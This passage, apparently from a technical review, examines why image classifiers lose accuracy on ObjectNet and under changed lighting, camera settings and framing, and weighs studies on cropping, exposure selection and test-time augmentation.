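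A fair test would use half of each class's photographs to find the best conditions and the other half to measure accuracy under them, so that only a real effect would carry over from the first half to the second. One could also choose the favourable condition in advance, as Abbas and Deny did when they compared rotated objects with upright ones. They found much lower accuracy on the rotated objects, so unusual poses probably explain part of the drop on ObjectNet, but the published breakdown is not enough to determine how much.

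### Retraining the last layer on ObjectNet

Barbu and colleagues made one exception to their ban on training with ObjectNet when they retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the photographs to see how quickly the model's accuracy would recover.

| ObjectNet photographs per class used in training | Accuracy, 113 shared classes | Accuracy, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | – |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
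| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

They consider these gains small compared with those in an earlier survey of 11 other datasets, where training on eight images per class raised accuracy by about 37 points on average. They conclude that ObjectNet is difficult because of its varied rotations, viewpoints and backgrounds, not because of some peculiarity of the photographs that a network could quickly learn.

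The comparison with the survey is not quite fair. The 37 points appear to be the gain over networks trained on a single image per class. ResNet-152 had already learned the 113 shared classes from more than a thousand ImageNet photographs each, so it had less left to learn from the first eight. With 64 photographs per class, accuracy on those classes still rose by 21 points, about half of the 40 to 45 points that networks lose on ObjectNet. Some of this gain may come from having fewer possible answers, if the new layer chose among 113 classes instead of ImageNet's 1,000.

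The test also underestimates what matching training images could achieve, because only the last layer learned from them. That layer can only recombine the features that earlier layers extract. If those features are nearly the same for a plate seen edge-on and a ruler, it cannot tell the two apart. In Touvron and colleagues' experiments with small test images, fine-tuning the last layers also recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Training all the layers on randomly posed objects might give much better results on ObjectNet, but Barbu and colleagues did not try this.

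### Cropping the photographs to the object

ImageNet photographs often show one object close up, while ObjectNet photographs show rooms in people's homes, where a mug may stand next to a keyboard and a lamp. If the mug is the labelled object, a network that predicts "keyboard" is marked wrong, even though there is a keyboard in the picture.

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, argued that much of the reported loss could come from training networks on single objects and then testing them on scenes with several. He drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 photographs from the shared classes, then tested six networks on the contents of the boxes.

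When he ran both tests with his own code, cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points over the full photographs. The gain was only 10 to 15 points over the accuracy that Barbu and colleagues had published for full photographs. His networks had scored lower than theirs on the full photographs, possibly because he did not average the answers over several altered copies of each picture. The first comparison measures the effect of cropping better, since everything else stayed the same.

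Borji estimates that even if cropping added 30 points to the published ObjectNet results, accuracy would still be at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet. The gap may be larger, because the ImageNet photographs in this comparison were not cropped to the object, and cropping them might have raised accuracy too.

Cropping removes most of the background and other objects and makes the labelled object larger in the network's input, but it does not change the object's pose or the camera's viewpoint. Clutter, background and object size together therefore account for a substantial part of the loss. Pose and viewpoint, along with lighting, blur and unusual versions of the objects, can account only for the loss that remains after cropping.

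Borji's experiment does not separate the effect of clutter from that of object size. A further test could do so by covering everything outside the box with grey and leaving the object at its original size. Results for individual classes suggest that clutter and size together matter a great deal for some objects. Cropping raised accuracy on bananas, for example, from 26.9% to 70.3%. Safety pins were the easiest class for almost every network, with or without cropping, and Borji noticed that the photographs of them usually show a single pin in someone's hand, at about the same distance from the camera.

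Clutter also makes recognition harder when the training images are equally cluttered. Borji fine-tuned three copies of an 18-layer network on 700 COCO photographs from ten classes and tested them on 300 others. The copy trained and tested on full photographs scored 66.9%, the copy that used photographs cropped to a box around the object scored 78.0%, and the copy that used the object alone against a dark background scored 80.3%. With so few test images, the difference between the last two could be chance, but the 11-point advantage of cropped over full photographs is probably real. All three copies were pretrained on ImageNet, which may have favoured the cropped photographs. Still, the result suggests that cropping helps on ObjectNet partly by making the task easier, not only by making the test images more like the training images.

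Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, found that the position of a crop matters much more on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. They resized each photograph to as many as 36 scales, cut out squares at nine positions, and counted how many photographs ResNet-50 could recognise from at least one crop at each position. On ObjectNet, the central position was up to 23 points better than the others, while on ImageNet the difference was no more than about 5 points. They attribute this to the tall shape of phone photographs, which leaves a lot of room around a central object.

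When Taesiri and colleagues counted a photograph as correct if any of its 324 crops produced the right answer, ResNet-50's accuracy on ObjectNet rose from 36% to 77%. They present this as an upper limit. It relies on selecting a crop after the results are known, whereas automatic cropping methods have to choose one without knowing the answer. Under the same scoring rule, 324 random guesses among the 313 classes would include the correct one for about 65% of the photographs.

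### How well people recognise the photographs

While drawing the boxes, Borji found many photographs that he considered hard even for people. In some, hands covered most of a sock or a shovel, a printer stood in dim light, or a pet food container was recognisable only from the writing on it. Some labels were wrong, and some classes were easy to confuse, such as bath towels with bed sheets, or padlocks with combination locks. The pictures that ResNet-152 classified correctly with the most confidence tended to look easy to him too.

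These are impressions, and Borji did not measure how often people fail. Barbu and colleagues had reported a preliminary accuracy of about 95% for seven people, who listed the objects they saw in each scene. Borji points out that listing objects is a different task from naming one particular object.

Four years after ObjectNet appeared, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), a group that included several of its creators, tested people on 2,500 photographs from ImageNet and 2,500 from ObjectNet. For this study, *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, they used 50 classes found in both datasets and cropped every photograph to the object. Each picture appeared on a screen for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed by a scrambled pattern, and the viewer then chose one of the 50 class names. After discarding faulty trials and pictures, they kept about 200,000 answers.

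People found the two sets about equally hard, and laboratory viewers who had 10 seconds were almost always right. This is good evidence that most ObjectNet pictures contain enough information to identify the object, but it does not fully answer Borji. Mayo and colleagues used every ImageNet validation image of the chosen classes, but only those ObjectNet photographs in which the cropped object was centred and clear. This selection may have left out many of the pictures Borji had in mind.

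They also tested networks on the cropped pictures and grouped the results by how long people needed to recognise each one. In the table, "easy" pictures are those most viewers recognised after 17 milliseconds, and "hard" pictures are those most viewers recognised only when they had 10 seconds.

| Network | Easy, ImageNet | Easy, ObjectNet | Hard, ImageNet | Hard, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
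| ResNet-152, trained on 20% of ImageNet | 86.9% | 58.1% | 44.2% | 13.6% |
| ResNet-152, trained on all of ImageNet | 93.8% | 85.5% | 72.7% | 30.7% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 98.1% | 97.4% | 72.3% | 70.1% |

The fully trained ResNet-152 scored 8 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet for pictures that people found easy, and 42 points lower for pictures they found hard. Both sets were cropped in the same way, so clutter and object size cannot explain much of this difference. The pictures' difficulty for people cannot explain much of it either. A mismatch with ImageNet's training photographs is more likely the cause, though the experiment does not separate the effect of pose from those of lighting, camera quality or unusual objects.

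Training on all of ImageNet instead of a fifth of it raised accuracy on ObjectNet despite the mismatch, by 27 points on the easy pictures and 17 on the hard ones. But accuracy on the hard ImageNet pictures rose even more, so the accuracy gap between the two sets of hard pictures widened from 31 to 42 points.

CLIP had almost no gap. The comparison somewhat favours CLIP, because Mayo and colleagues had fine-tuned all the other networks on ImageNet pictures of the 50 classes. They mention using validation as well as training images for this, and the ImageNet test pictures came from the validation set. Both the fine-tuning and the use of validation images would tend to raise the other networks' ImageNet scores and so widen their gaps. Even so, CLIP recognised more than twice as many of the hard ObjectNet pictures as ResNet-152 did.

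### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Mayo, Lu and colleagues (2022) noted in *Growing ObjectNet* that models trained on images and text had greatly narrowed the gap, although classes outside ImageNet remained difficult. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which presents a family of vision-language models from Meta, appears to report the highest ObjectNet accuracy since then, with 88.2% on the classes shared with ImageNet and 79.0% on all 313. The largest model reached these scores without training on ObjectNet or on ImageNet's labels. It compares a picture with a short text for each class and picks the closest match.

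Its developers trained it on 5.4 billion web images with their accompanying text, then on 22 million videos with captions generated by another model. The video training raised accuracy on the shared ObjectNet classes from 87.1% to 88.2%, but on ImageNet only from 85.2% to 85.4%. Videos can show an object from different angles, which might explain the larger gain on ObjectNet. The video captions were also more detailed than ordinary web text, and the developers attribute the improvement to well-matched pairs of video and text.

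The table compares four vision-language models from their tests. DFN is an earlier model from another group.

| Model | Images in training | ImageNet | ObjectNet, 113 shared classes | ObjectNet, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFN (H+) | 5 billion | 84.3% | 79.6% | – |
| Perception Encoder, medium | 5.4 billion | 83.5% | 84.7% | 74.3% |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 10 billion | 85.0% | 88.0% | 78.1% |
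| Perception Encoder, largest | 5.4 billion | 85.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% |

The scores on ImageNet and ObjectNet are not directly comparable, because the ImageNet test has 1,000 classes, many of them very similar. The differences between models are more informative. DFN is slightly more accurate than the medium Perception Encoder on ImageNet but 5 points less accurate on ObjectNet. Tschannen and colleagues point out that DFN's developers selected its training pictures with a filter that had been fine-tuned on ImageNet and two other standard datasets. Such a filter may favour pictures that resemble ImageNet's, which would help less with objects in unusual poses than with ImageNet. The models also differ in size and training method, so this is only one possible explanation.

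In a later comparison that did not include ObjectNet, *IronViT* (2026) reports that SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder had the highest average accuracy of the models tested on ImageNet and four altered or harder versions of it. Size alone does not explain the high ObjectNet scores. The smallest Perception Encoder, whose image network has about 90 million parameters, scored 71.9% on the shared classes, partly because it was trained to imitate the largest one. LiT-22B, an older model with more than ten times as many parameters as the largest Perception Encoder, scored 87.6%.

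## Lighting and camera settings

Workers photographed the ObjectNet objects in whatever light their homes had, so the dataset cannot show how much lighting matters. To measure the effect of the light or the camera, researchers need to photograph the same object repeatedly and change nothing else.

### How light and exposure change a picture

The direction of the light determines which surfaces are bright. A matte surface reflects light in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the incoming light and a line perpendicular to the surface. If a lamp shines at 30 degrees to this line on the left face of a box and at 60 degrees on the right face, the left face is 0.87/0.50 = 1.7 times as bright as the right. If the lamp moves to the other side, the right face is brighter. Shadows and highlights also move, and they create edges that are not part of the object.

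Images captured with less light are noisier relative to the signal, because photons arrive at random times. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count typically varies by √N, which is 1% of the signal for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100.

The camera then decides how much of the light to collect and how strongly to amplify it. Roughly, a pixel's recorded value is

min(M, g × (E × A × t + n)).

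E is the light from that part of the scene, A the area of the lens opening (the aperture), t the time the shutter stays open, n the noise, g the amplification (set by the ISO number), and M the largest value the file can hold. A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves. A wider aperture leaves less of the scene in focus, and a higher ISO amplifies the noise along with the signal.

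Software can normalise a picture's brightness by subtracting the mean pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation. If the light or amplification changes every value I to aI + b, the normalised picture stays the same. But normalisation cannot correct a change in light direction that brightens one face of a box and darkens another. It also rescales noise along with signal, and it cannot distinguish two surfaces that were both recorded at the maximum pixel value.

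### The same pictures under different camera settings

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of camera settings with a real camera. They showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes on a large screen in a blacked-out room and photographed each with the room's lamps on and off. Their dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. For the 1,000 pictures in its test half, they used 27 combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture, plus five shots with automatic exposure.

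The screen was flat and still, so shutter speed caused no motion blur and aperture hardly affected focus. The settings mainly changed brightness and noise. The brightest combination had 250 times the shutter time, 64 times the ISO and about 10 times the aperture area of the darkest, which multiplied brightness by about 160,000.

| Model | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of 27 settings | Best setting |
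|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP, largest tested | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2, largest tested | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

With the lamps on, ResNet-50 scored about 79% at the best few camera settings and 4.5% at the worst few. Baek and colleagues picked the best setting after seeing the results, so luck may have raised its score, but by no more than two or three points with 1,000 pictures per setting. Under automatic exposure, switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 points, probably because a screen gives off its own light.

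Automatic exposure did worse than an average manual setting for most of the models. Baek and colleagues point out that camera makers design automatic exposure to please people, and that some of the pictures the models classified best looked too pale for people to make out easily. The set-up may also have contributed, since a bright screen in a black room is a difficult scene for a light meter.

### Digital and real changes in training

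Developers often digitally alter the brightness and colours of training pictures, hoping to prepare a model for different lighting. Baek and colleagues tested this approach by fine-tuning ResNet-50 in several ways. They compared its accuracy on ImageNet-ES with its accuracy on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of ImageNet pictures digitally altered with noise, blur, brightness changes and other effects.

| Fine-tuning pictures | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
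|---|---|---|---|
| Originals, cropped and flipped | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| The same, with simple colour changes | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| The same, with stronger digital alterations as well | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Half originals, half ImageNet-ES photographs, cropped and flipped | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Half and half, with all the digital alterations | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Training with the stronger alterations raised accuracy by about 6 points on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of digitally altered pictures, but did not help on the real photographs in ImageNet-ES. ImageNet-C averages over many kinds of alteration, so its score does not measure lighting alone. Replacing half of the training pictures with real photographs raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by about 6 points. However, those photographs came from the same camera, room and screen as the test photographs, so the gain might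 be smaller with another camera.

Xiao, Guo and colleagues compared varied and uniform lighting more directly in *Generalization Gap in Data Augmentation* (2024). They trained six networks to tell ten toy dogs apart, using about 15,000 photographs taken under either 15 combinations of light colour and intensity or only one. The test photographs had the same light colours, but the intensity changed continuously. The networks scored 98–100% after training with 15 combinations and 26–38% after training with one. Digitally recolouring the single-lighting photographs, based on measurements of a grey card under each light, recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

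The experiment's design probably contributed to this very large loss. The networks were small and were trained only on these photographs, in which colour may have been an easy way to tell the toys apart. The 15 lightings also covered the range used in the test, so the experiment shows the combined benefit of varying the training lighting and matching it to the test.

### New combinations of object and light

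A model trained on cups and on other objects under red light may never have seen a cup under red light. Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations*, used a robot arm to photograph five objects under five lights. They trained ResNet-18 on 10, 15 or 20 of the 25 combinations, using 800 photographs each time, and tested it on the rest. Even with 20 combinations in training, accuracy was more than 10 points lower on the unseen combinations than on new photographs of the familiar ones. The gap narrowed as the number of training combinations increased. Because the number of photographs stayed the same, this improvement came from the greater variety of combinations.

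One of their remedies adds a penalty to the training objective,

λ × ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖,

where x and x′ are two pictures of the same class, g(x) is the network's internal representation of x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network then has to represent a cup similarly under every light. With 15 combinations in training, this raised accuracy on the missing ones by about 20 points. Training for 1,000 passes over the data instead of 100 could also help, because accuracy on the missing combinations kept rising long after accuracy on the familiar ones had levelled off. But Sakai and colleagues tuned these methods on unseen combinations in a separate trial, and developers who have no such photographs could not do the same.

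The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of light direction, because its five lights differed mostly in colour. One was a ceiling lamp, and the other four were white, red, green and blue spotlights in front of the object. Alcorn and colleagues varied the lighting of their randomly posed 3D objects between bright, medium and dark, and found that accuracy typically differed by only 2.3 percentage points. Median accuracy was about 3% and had little room to fall, so the small difference does not show that lighting is harmless.

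### Choosing camera settings for the model

A camera can try several settings and keep the picture that suits the model best, which is an alternative to preparing the model for bad exposures. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han et al., 2025) introduces Lens, a system that does this without labels or retraining. The classifier turns each class score f_c into a probability, e^(f_c) / Σ e^(f_k), and Lens uses the highest probability as its measure of confidence. If three captures of a scene give top probabilities of 0.35, 0.62 and 0.88, Lens keeps the third. This works if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, but fails when a poor picture produces a confident error.

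Lens was tested on ImageNet-ES, which contains photographs of pictures shown on a screen, and on a new set, ImageNet-ES Diverse, which contains photographs of prints of the same 1,000 pictures under six lighting conditions. Averaged over 12 models, accuracy rose from 59.8% with automatic exposure to 85.6% with Lens on the screen photographs, and from 34.2% to 59.8% on the photographs of prints.

Most of this gain seems to come from avoiding bad exposures rather than adapting to each scene. All 11 models tested in both studies were slightly more accurate on the screen photographs with the best setting from the original ImageNet-ES study than with Lens (80.1% against 78.6% for ResNet-50). On the prints, one fixed setting averaged 58.3%, almost as much as Lens, even though the lighting varied. But finding these settings required knowing the correct labels, which Lens does not need.

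Always choosing the best of the 27 captures would give an accuracy of 95.4% on the screen photographs and 77.3% on the prints. These upper limits are partly due to luck, since 27 random guesses among 200 classes would include the right class about 13% of the time.

Taking all 27 pictures requires 2.41 seconds of shutter time (9 × 1/4 + 9 × 1/60 + 9 × 1/1000), not counting the time needed to change settings, read the sensor and run the classifier. Dropping the nine slowest pictures reduces the total to 0.16 seconds. This did not reduce EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on the screen pictures, but its accuracy on the prints fell from 39.6% to 31.4%, because dim objects need long exposures. With only the six fastest pictures, ResNet-18 recognised 71% of the screen pictures and 2% of the prints. *ADEPT*, a 2026 project on camera control for robots, describes Lens as a method for nearly static scenes.

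A later test by Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), reported in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, casts doubt on the size of the benefit. They reprinted 20 of the same pictures and photographed them in four ways, under five light intensities. The table gives average accuracy for the same models.

| Photographs of the 20 pictures | Automatic exposure | Lens | Perfect choice of capture |
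|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES Diverse | 28.4% | 49.0% | 74.6% |
| New, small print | 53.9% | 52.3% | 79.2% |
| New, small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% | 81.3% |
| New, large print | 86.3% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| New, large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 95.8% |

With so few pictures, the small lead of automatic exposure could be chance, but Lens's 20-point advantage has clearly disappeared. The automatic photographs in the original set were noticeably darker and blurrier, which made automatic exposure easy to beat. Yuan and colleagues also found no average advantage for Lens when they tested four real objects under three lightings, including one from behind. Always choosing the best capture would still add 8 to 25 points in the new set-ups, so better selection methods could be useful. Print size mattered even more. At the same zoom, larger prints raised accuracy under automatic exposure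 by 32 points.

Confidence is only an indirect sign that a picture resembles the training images. Im, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement Plasticity*, compare the two directly. For each layer of CLIP's image network, their software calculates the mean μ and variance σ² of the features in a capture, and compares them with the values μ_s and σ_s² for ImageNet pictures. It keeps the captures with the highest score

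S = −(1/L) Σ (‖μ − μ_s‖² + ‖σ² − σ_s²‖²), summed over the L layers.

It then makes altered copies of these captures and takes a vote among the most confident predictions. On the screen photographs, CLIP scored 49.0% with automatic exposure, 82.5% with Lens and 87.9% with this method. On the prints, the scores were 37.7%, 61.1% and 67.3%. Some of the improvement over Lens comes from the voting, but how much is unknown. Both datasets also have the weak automatic-exposure photographs that Yuan and colleagues criticised.

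Im and colleagues also digitally changed the brightness and colours of the photographs taken with automatic settings, and combined this with seven existing methods of adapting CLIP during testing. This lowered accuracy in 13 of 14 comparisons. Like cropping, such changes can't recover information that the camera didn't record.

### Vision-language models in low light

Robots and phones often have to work with dark pictures. *DarkQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on about 9,400 multiple-choice questions about indoor scenes, with the light digitally reduced to five levels, from 1/4 to 1/512 of the original. One version of the images had only this reduction, and another also had simulated sensor noise.

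Image files store brightness on a curve, so reducing the light by a factor of 2^k multiplies a stored value by 2^(−k/2.2). At the darkest level, k is 9 and the brightest possible value falls from 255 to 15. The picture then has at most 16 levels per colour channel instead of 256, and brightening it again cannot restore the lost gradations.

All the models became less accurate as the light fell, and noise lowered their accuracy further. At the two darkest levels, some scored 30–35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 answered "black" to 88% of the colour questions at the darkest level and missed 89% of the objects it was asked about. Software that brightens and cleans dark images improved accuracy at the two darkest levels but reduced it at the three milder ones.

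Lost information probably explains much of this, because people also struggle with such pictures. In a separate test with open-ended questions, reducing the light to 1/181 of its original level lowered people's score from 85.1% to 50.7%, but GPT-4o's only from 75.0% to 66.8%. A model receives pixel values as numbers, so it may be able to use differences too faint for people to see on a screen. It can also guess some answers from the question.

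Correcting only the pictures that need it might avoid the harm from unnecessary brightening. In *RoboStressBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system that identifies what is wrong with a picture, such as underexposure or glare, applies a suitable correction, and gives the model both the original and the corrected picture. The gains were modest. Among the newer models they tested, the Qwen3.6 family's score fell from 64.3% to 40.1% on pictures edited to be harder, but those edits changed material, viewpoint and the arrangement of objects as well as lighting.

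Results for pictures labelled "night" vary between benchmarks. In *SynDORBench* (2026), many vision-language models exceeded an F1 score of 0.8 by day, but none reached it at night. (F1 falls with both missed and false detections.) In *VLAN* (2026), a navigation benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded in 42% of night scenes, 39% of daytime scenes and 33% of dusk scenes. The scenes differ in more than lighting, so these figures do not isolate its effect. A brightly lit street at night may also give the camera more light than an unlit one at dusk.

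## Cropping and zooming the test image to suit the model

Choosing better settings requires control of the camera. Software can still crop or zoom a finished photograph, without changing the model, so that the object has about the size and position that objects usually had in training.

The procedure is to find the object, choose a margin around it, crop, resize the crop to the network's input size, and classify it. Suppose a mug is 100 pixels wide in a square photograph 1,000 pixels wide. If the software resizes the whole photograph to 224 pixels, the mug is about 22 pixels wide. If it first crops a 200-pixel square around the mug, the mug ends up 112 pixels wide. Raising the test resolution would also enlarge the mug, but it would leave nearby objects, such as a keyboard, in the frame.

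If the software crops the wrong region, the classifier never receives the object. A narrow margin around the object may remove surroundings that help to identify it, while a wide one leaves clutter and keeps the object small. Enlarging the object can also blur it. A mug 20 pixels wide would have to be enlarged 5.6 times to reach 112 pixels, which creates the mismatch in sharpness that Singh and Davis studied.

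### Clutter and object size in ImageNet-A

Borji's hand-drawn crops on ObjectNet both removed clutter and enlarged the object. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two effects in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*. They used ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. Its creators kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, so this network scores 0% by design.

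Ten volunteers drew boxes around the objects in 7,373 of the photographs. When the software cropped each photograph to its box and enlarged the crop to 224 pixels, ResNet-50 recognised 25.2% of the objects.

To test crops with little enlargement, Li and colleagues calculated how large each object would be if the whole photograph were 224 pixels wide, then resized the object's crop to the next size up among 14, 28, 56, 112 and 224 pixels. For example, an object 107 pixels long filled a 112-pixel crop. They also tested every crop at twice that width.

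| Object's longer side in the 224-pixel photograph | Photographs | Accuracy, crop with little enlargement | Accuracy, crop twice as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113–224 pixels | 2,140 | 11.9% | 13.8% |
| 57–112 pixels | 2,213 | 23.8% | 31.0% |
| 29–56 pixels | 2,034 | 19.7% | 37.6% |
| 15–28 pixels | 868 | 7.6% | 27.5% |
| 7–14 pixels | 118 | 0.8% | 6.8% |
| All | 7,373 | 16.9% | 27.0% |

Li and colleagues attribute the rise from 0% to 16.9% mainly to the removal of clutter, and the further rise to 25.2% mainly to the larger objects. The table does show that enlargement matters most for small objects, but the split itself is unreliable for three reasons:

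- The starting point of 0% comes from the way the creators selected the photographs. Almost any change to a picture will turn some of ResNet-50's errors into correct answers, even if it does not make the object easier to recognise.
- The crops with "little enlargement" could still nearly double an object's size. An object 60 pixels long also went into a 112-pixel crop.
- ResNet-50 copes badly with small inputs of any kind, as Touvron and colleagues found, so some of the apparent benefit of larger objects may come from returning the network to its usual input size.

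Other networks give a better estimate of the total benefit, although the selection affects them too if their errors resemble ResNet-50's. Hand-drawn crops raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, from 38.1% to 49.3%, and that of a version with more robust training from 44.7% to 59.6%.

An automatic method achieved about three-fifths of that last gain. Li and colleagues trained a detector on ImageNet images with bounding boxes, used it to propose 20 regions in each photograph, and classified each region with the robust EfficientNet-B7. Taking the most confident prediction raised accuracy from 44.7% to 54.0%.

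Many objects remained difficult even when they filled a normal share of the frame. Li and colleagues assembled 3,286 reframed photographs of objects that ResNet-50 still could not recognise after cropping. The best network they tested scored 49.6%, while two people scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600. Cropping cannot correct for an object's unusual shape or reveal an object hidden behind another.

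### Guided cropping for CLIP

Saranrittichai, Munoz and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Visual Classification with Guided Cropping*, developed an automatic method for CLIP. CLIP first classifies the whole photograph, and the software keeps its five most likely classes. OWL-ViT, a detector that searches for objects by name, then looks for each of the five. The software takes the box with the highest detection score, makes it square and widens it to

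crop width = b + α(w − b),

where b is the width of the box, w the width of the photograph and α the margin, usually 0.2. For a 100-pixel box in a 1,000-pixel photograph, the crop is 100 + 0.2 × 900 = 280 pixels wide. CLIP then chooses among the five classes again, this time from the crop.

The test set had 12,419 ImageNet photographs. In 2,334 of them, the box around the object covered no more than 20% of the image.

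| CLIP's image network | All photographs, uncropped | All photographs, cropped | Small objects, uncropped | Small objects, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 63.6% | 63.6% | 52.8% | 55.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.6% | 68.1% | 57.8% | 58.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.2% | 75.0% | 64.8% | 66.0% |

Cropping did not help on the full set, where most objects were already large. On small objects it added between 0.9 and 2.4 points, at most about a fifth of the gap between the small objects and the full set. The rest of the gap may come from lost detail, imperfect boxes, or other things that make photographs of small objects harder to recognize.

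Accuracy fell when the margin parameter α was below about 0.1, perhaps because a tight crop makes the object's outline unclear. Even with the usual margin, cropping sometimes removed important context. In one photograph, CLIP mistook a tiny space shuttle for a missile after cropping, and Saranrittichai and colleagues suggest that the distant ground had helped to tell the two apart.

A compromise is to average CLIP's scores over 11 crops, ranging from a tight box around the object to the whole photograph. Every crop then contains the object, but only a few include its distant surroundings. This method raised the smallest model's accuracy on small objects to 56.0%, compared with 53.5% for an average over 11 random crops that each kept at least 90% of the photograph's width.

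The detector was much better at finding objects than at naming them. When Saranrittichai and colleagues used OWL-ViT alone as a classifier, it scored 20.3%, and it once drew a good box around a tiger shark but labelled it a snoek, another long fish. Searching for the five classes one at a time also worked better than searching for them all at once, since one failed search still leaves four others.

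Networks trained on ImageNet's labels generally gained less from guided cropping. On small objects, the accuracy of two vision transformers changed by no more than half a point, though a third transformer gained 2.5 points. Saranrittichai and colleagues suggest that such networks have learned to use the background as a clue. The test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs, so the background was still useful, and cropping removed it.

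### How many errors a different crop could correct

Taesiri and colleagues' 324 crops per image had an even more striking effect on ImageNet than on ObjectNet. ResNet-50 recognised 75.8% of the ImageNet photographs from the usual centre crop, and 96.8% from at least one of the 324. Choosing a different crop for each image could therefore correct about 87% of its errors. AlexNet, a model from 2012, went from 56.2% to 90.0%.

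Like the ObjectNet figure, these are upper bounds, and the accuracy achievable without the labels may be far lower. Suppose a network cannot tell two breeds of dog apart and names each half the time, depending on small details of the framing, so its real accuracy is 50%. If its answers on ten crops are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. But the crops that give wrong answers look just as convincing, so software without the label cannot pick out a right one.

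Blind guessing explains only part of the result. With 1,000 classes, 324 random guesses would include the right one about 28% of the time. (Taesiri and colleagues give 32.4%, which ignores repeated guesses.) With only the 36 most useful crops, ResNet-50 still reached 94.5%, compared with 3.5% for random guessing. However, Taesiri and colleagues used the labels to choose those crops, which would inflate the 94.5%, as would confusion between similar classes. The bound is more informative about failures. For 3.2% of the photographs, ResNet-50 was wrong on all 324 crops.

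Taesiri and colleagues collected such failures in ImageNet-Hard, a set of 10,980 pictures from several datasets that a large CLIP model misclassified in every crop. An EfficientNet with 800-pixel inputs had the highest accuracy, 39.0%, compared with 88.4% on ImageNet. They estimate that 14.7% of the labels are wrong, which explains some of the remaining errors.

Enlarging every picture and keeping the centre is a simple method that needs no labels. On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, this helped the networks trained on ImageNet, but any enlargement or reduction from the usual scale made CLIP less accurate. Guided cropping helped CLIP only with small objects.

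### Averaging over several crops

Software that cannot identify the best crop can classify several and average the results. For N crops, the averaged probability of class c is

p(c) = (1/N) Σ p_i(c),

where p_i(c) is the probability from crop i. Averaging reduces the effect of accidents in framing, which can be considerable. When Saranrittichai and colleagues took ten random crops of each photograph, all at least 90% as wide as the original, CLIP gave the same answer to all ten for only about 60% of the photographs.

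Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020), in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, averaged predictions across 30 versions of each ImageNet photograph, combining five positions, three scales and mirror images. Accuracy rose from 69.4% to 71.0% for ResNet-18 and from 75.8% to 76.9% for ResNet-50. But averaging also introduced many new errors. For ResNet-18, a little over a third of the labels it changed ended up wrong.

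Crops tend to favour small or off-centre objects. In one photograph labelled "palace", averaging over crops changed the answer to "dome". Crops can also leave out the feature that identifies an object. In a collection of flower photographs, averaging helped most with roses, whose petal texture is visible in almost any crop, and hurt most with bougainvilleas, whose small white stamens are easy to cut off.

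Shanmugam and colleagues therefore learned a separate weight for each kind of crop, using labelled images from the test collection. Compared with plain averaging, this raised a small network's accuracy on the flowers from 90.5% to 92.6%, but it did not improve ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet.

Results from Taesiri and colleagues show how much the benefit depends on the network and the pictures. The ten crops in the table are the centre, the four corners and the mirror images of all five. The last column averages over roughly 135 to 140 zoomed-in crops.

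| Network | Test pictures | Centre crop | Average of ten crops | Average of zoomed-in crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.8% | 77.4% | 77.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ObjectNet | 36.2% | 29.9% | 34.2% |
| ViT-B/32, trained on ImageNet | ImageNet | 75.8% | 77.9% | 79.3% |
| ViT-B/32, trained on ImageNet | ObjectNet | 30.9% | 25.0% | 33.9% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | ImageNet | 75.0% | 77.0% | 74.5% |
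| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | ObjectNet | 66.3% | 65.0% | 58.1% |

Using ten crops of each test image raised the accuracy of all three networks on ImageNet but lowered it on ObjectNet, probably because crops from the corners of a tall phone photograph often miss an object in the center. Zoomed-in crops also lowered accuracy on sketches, from 22.9% to 17.8% for ResNet-50. Sketches have little texture to magnify, and recognizing one may require the whole outline.

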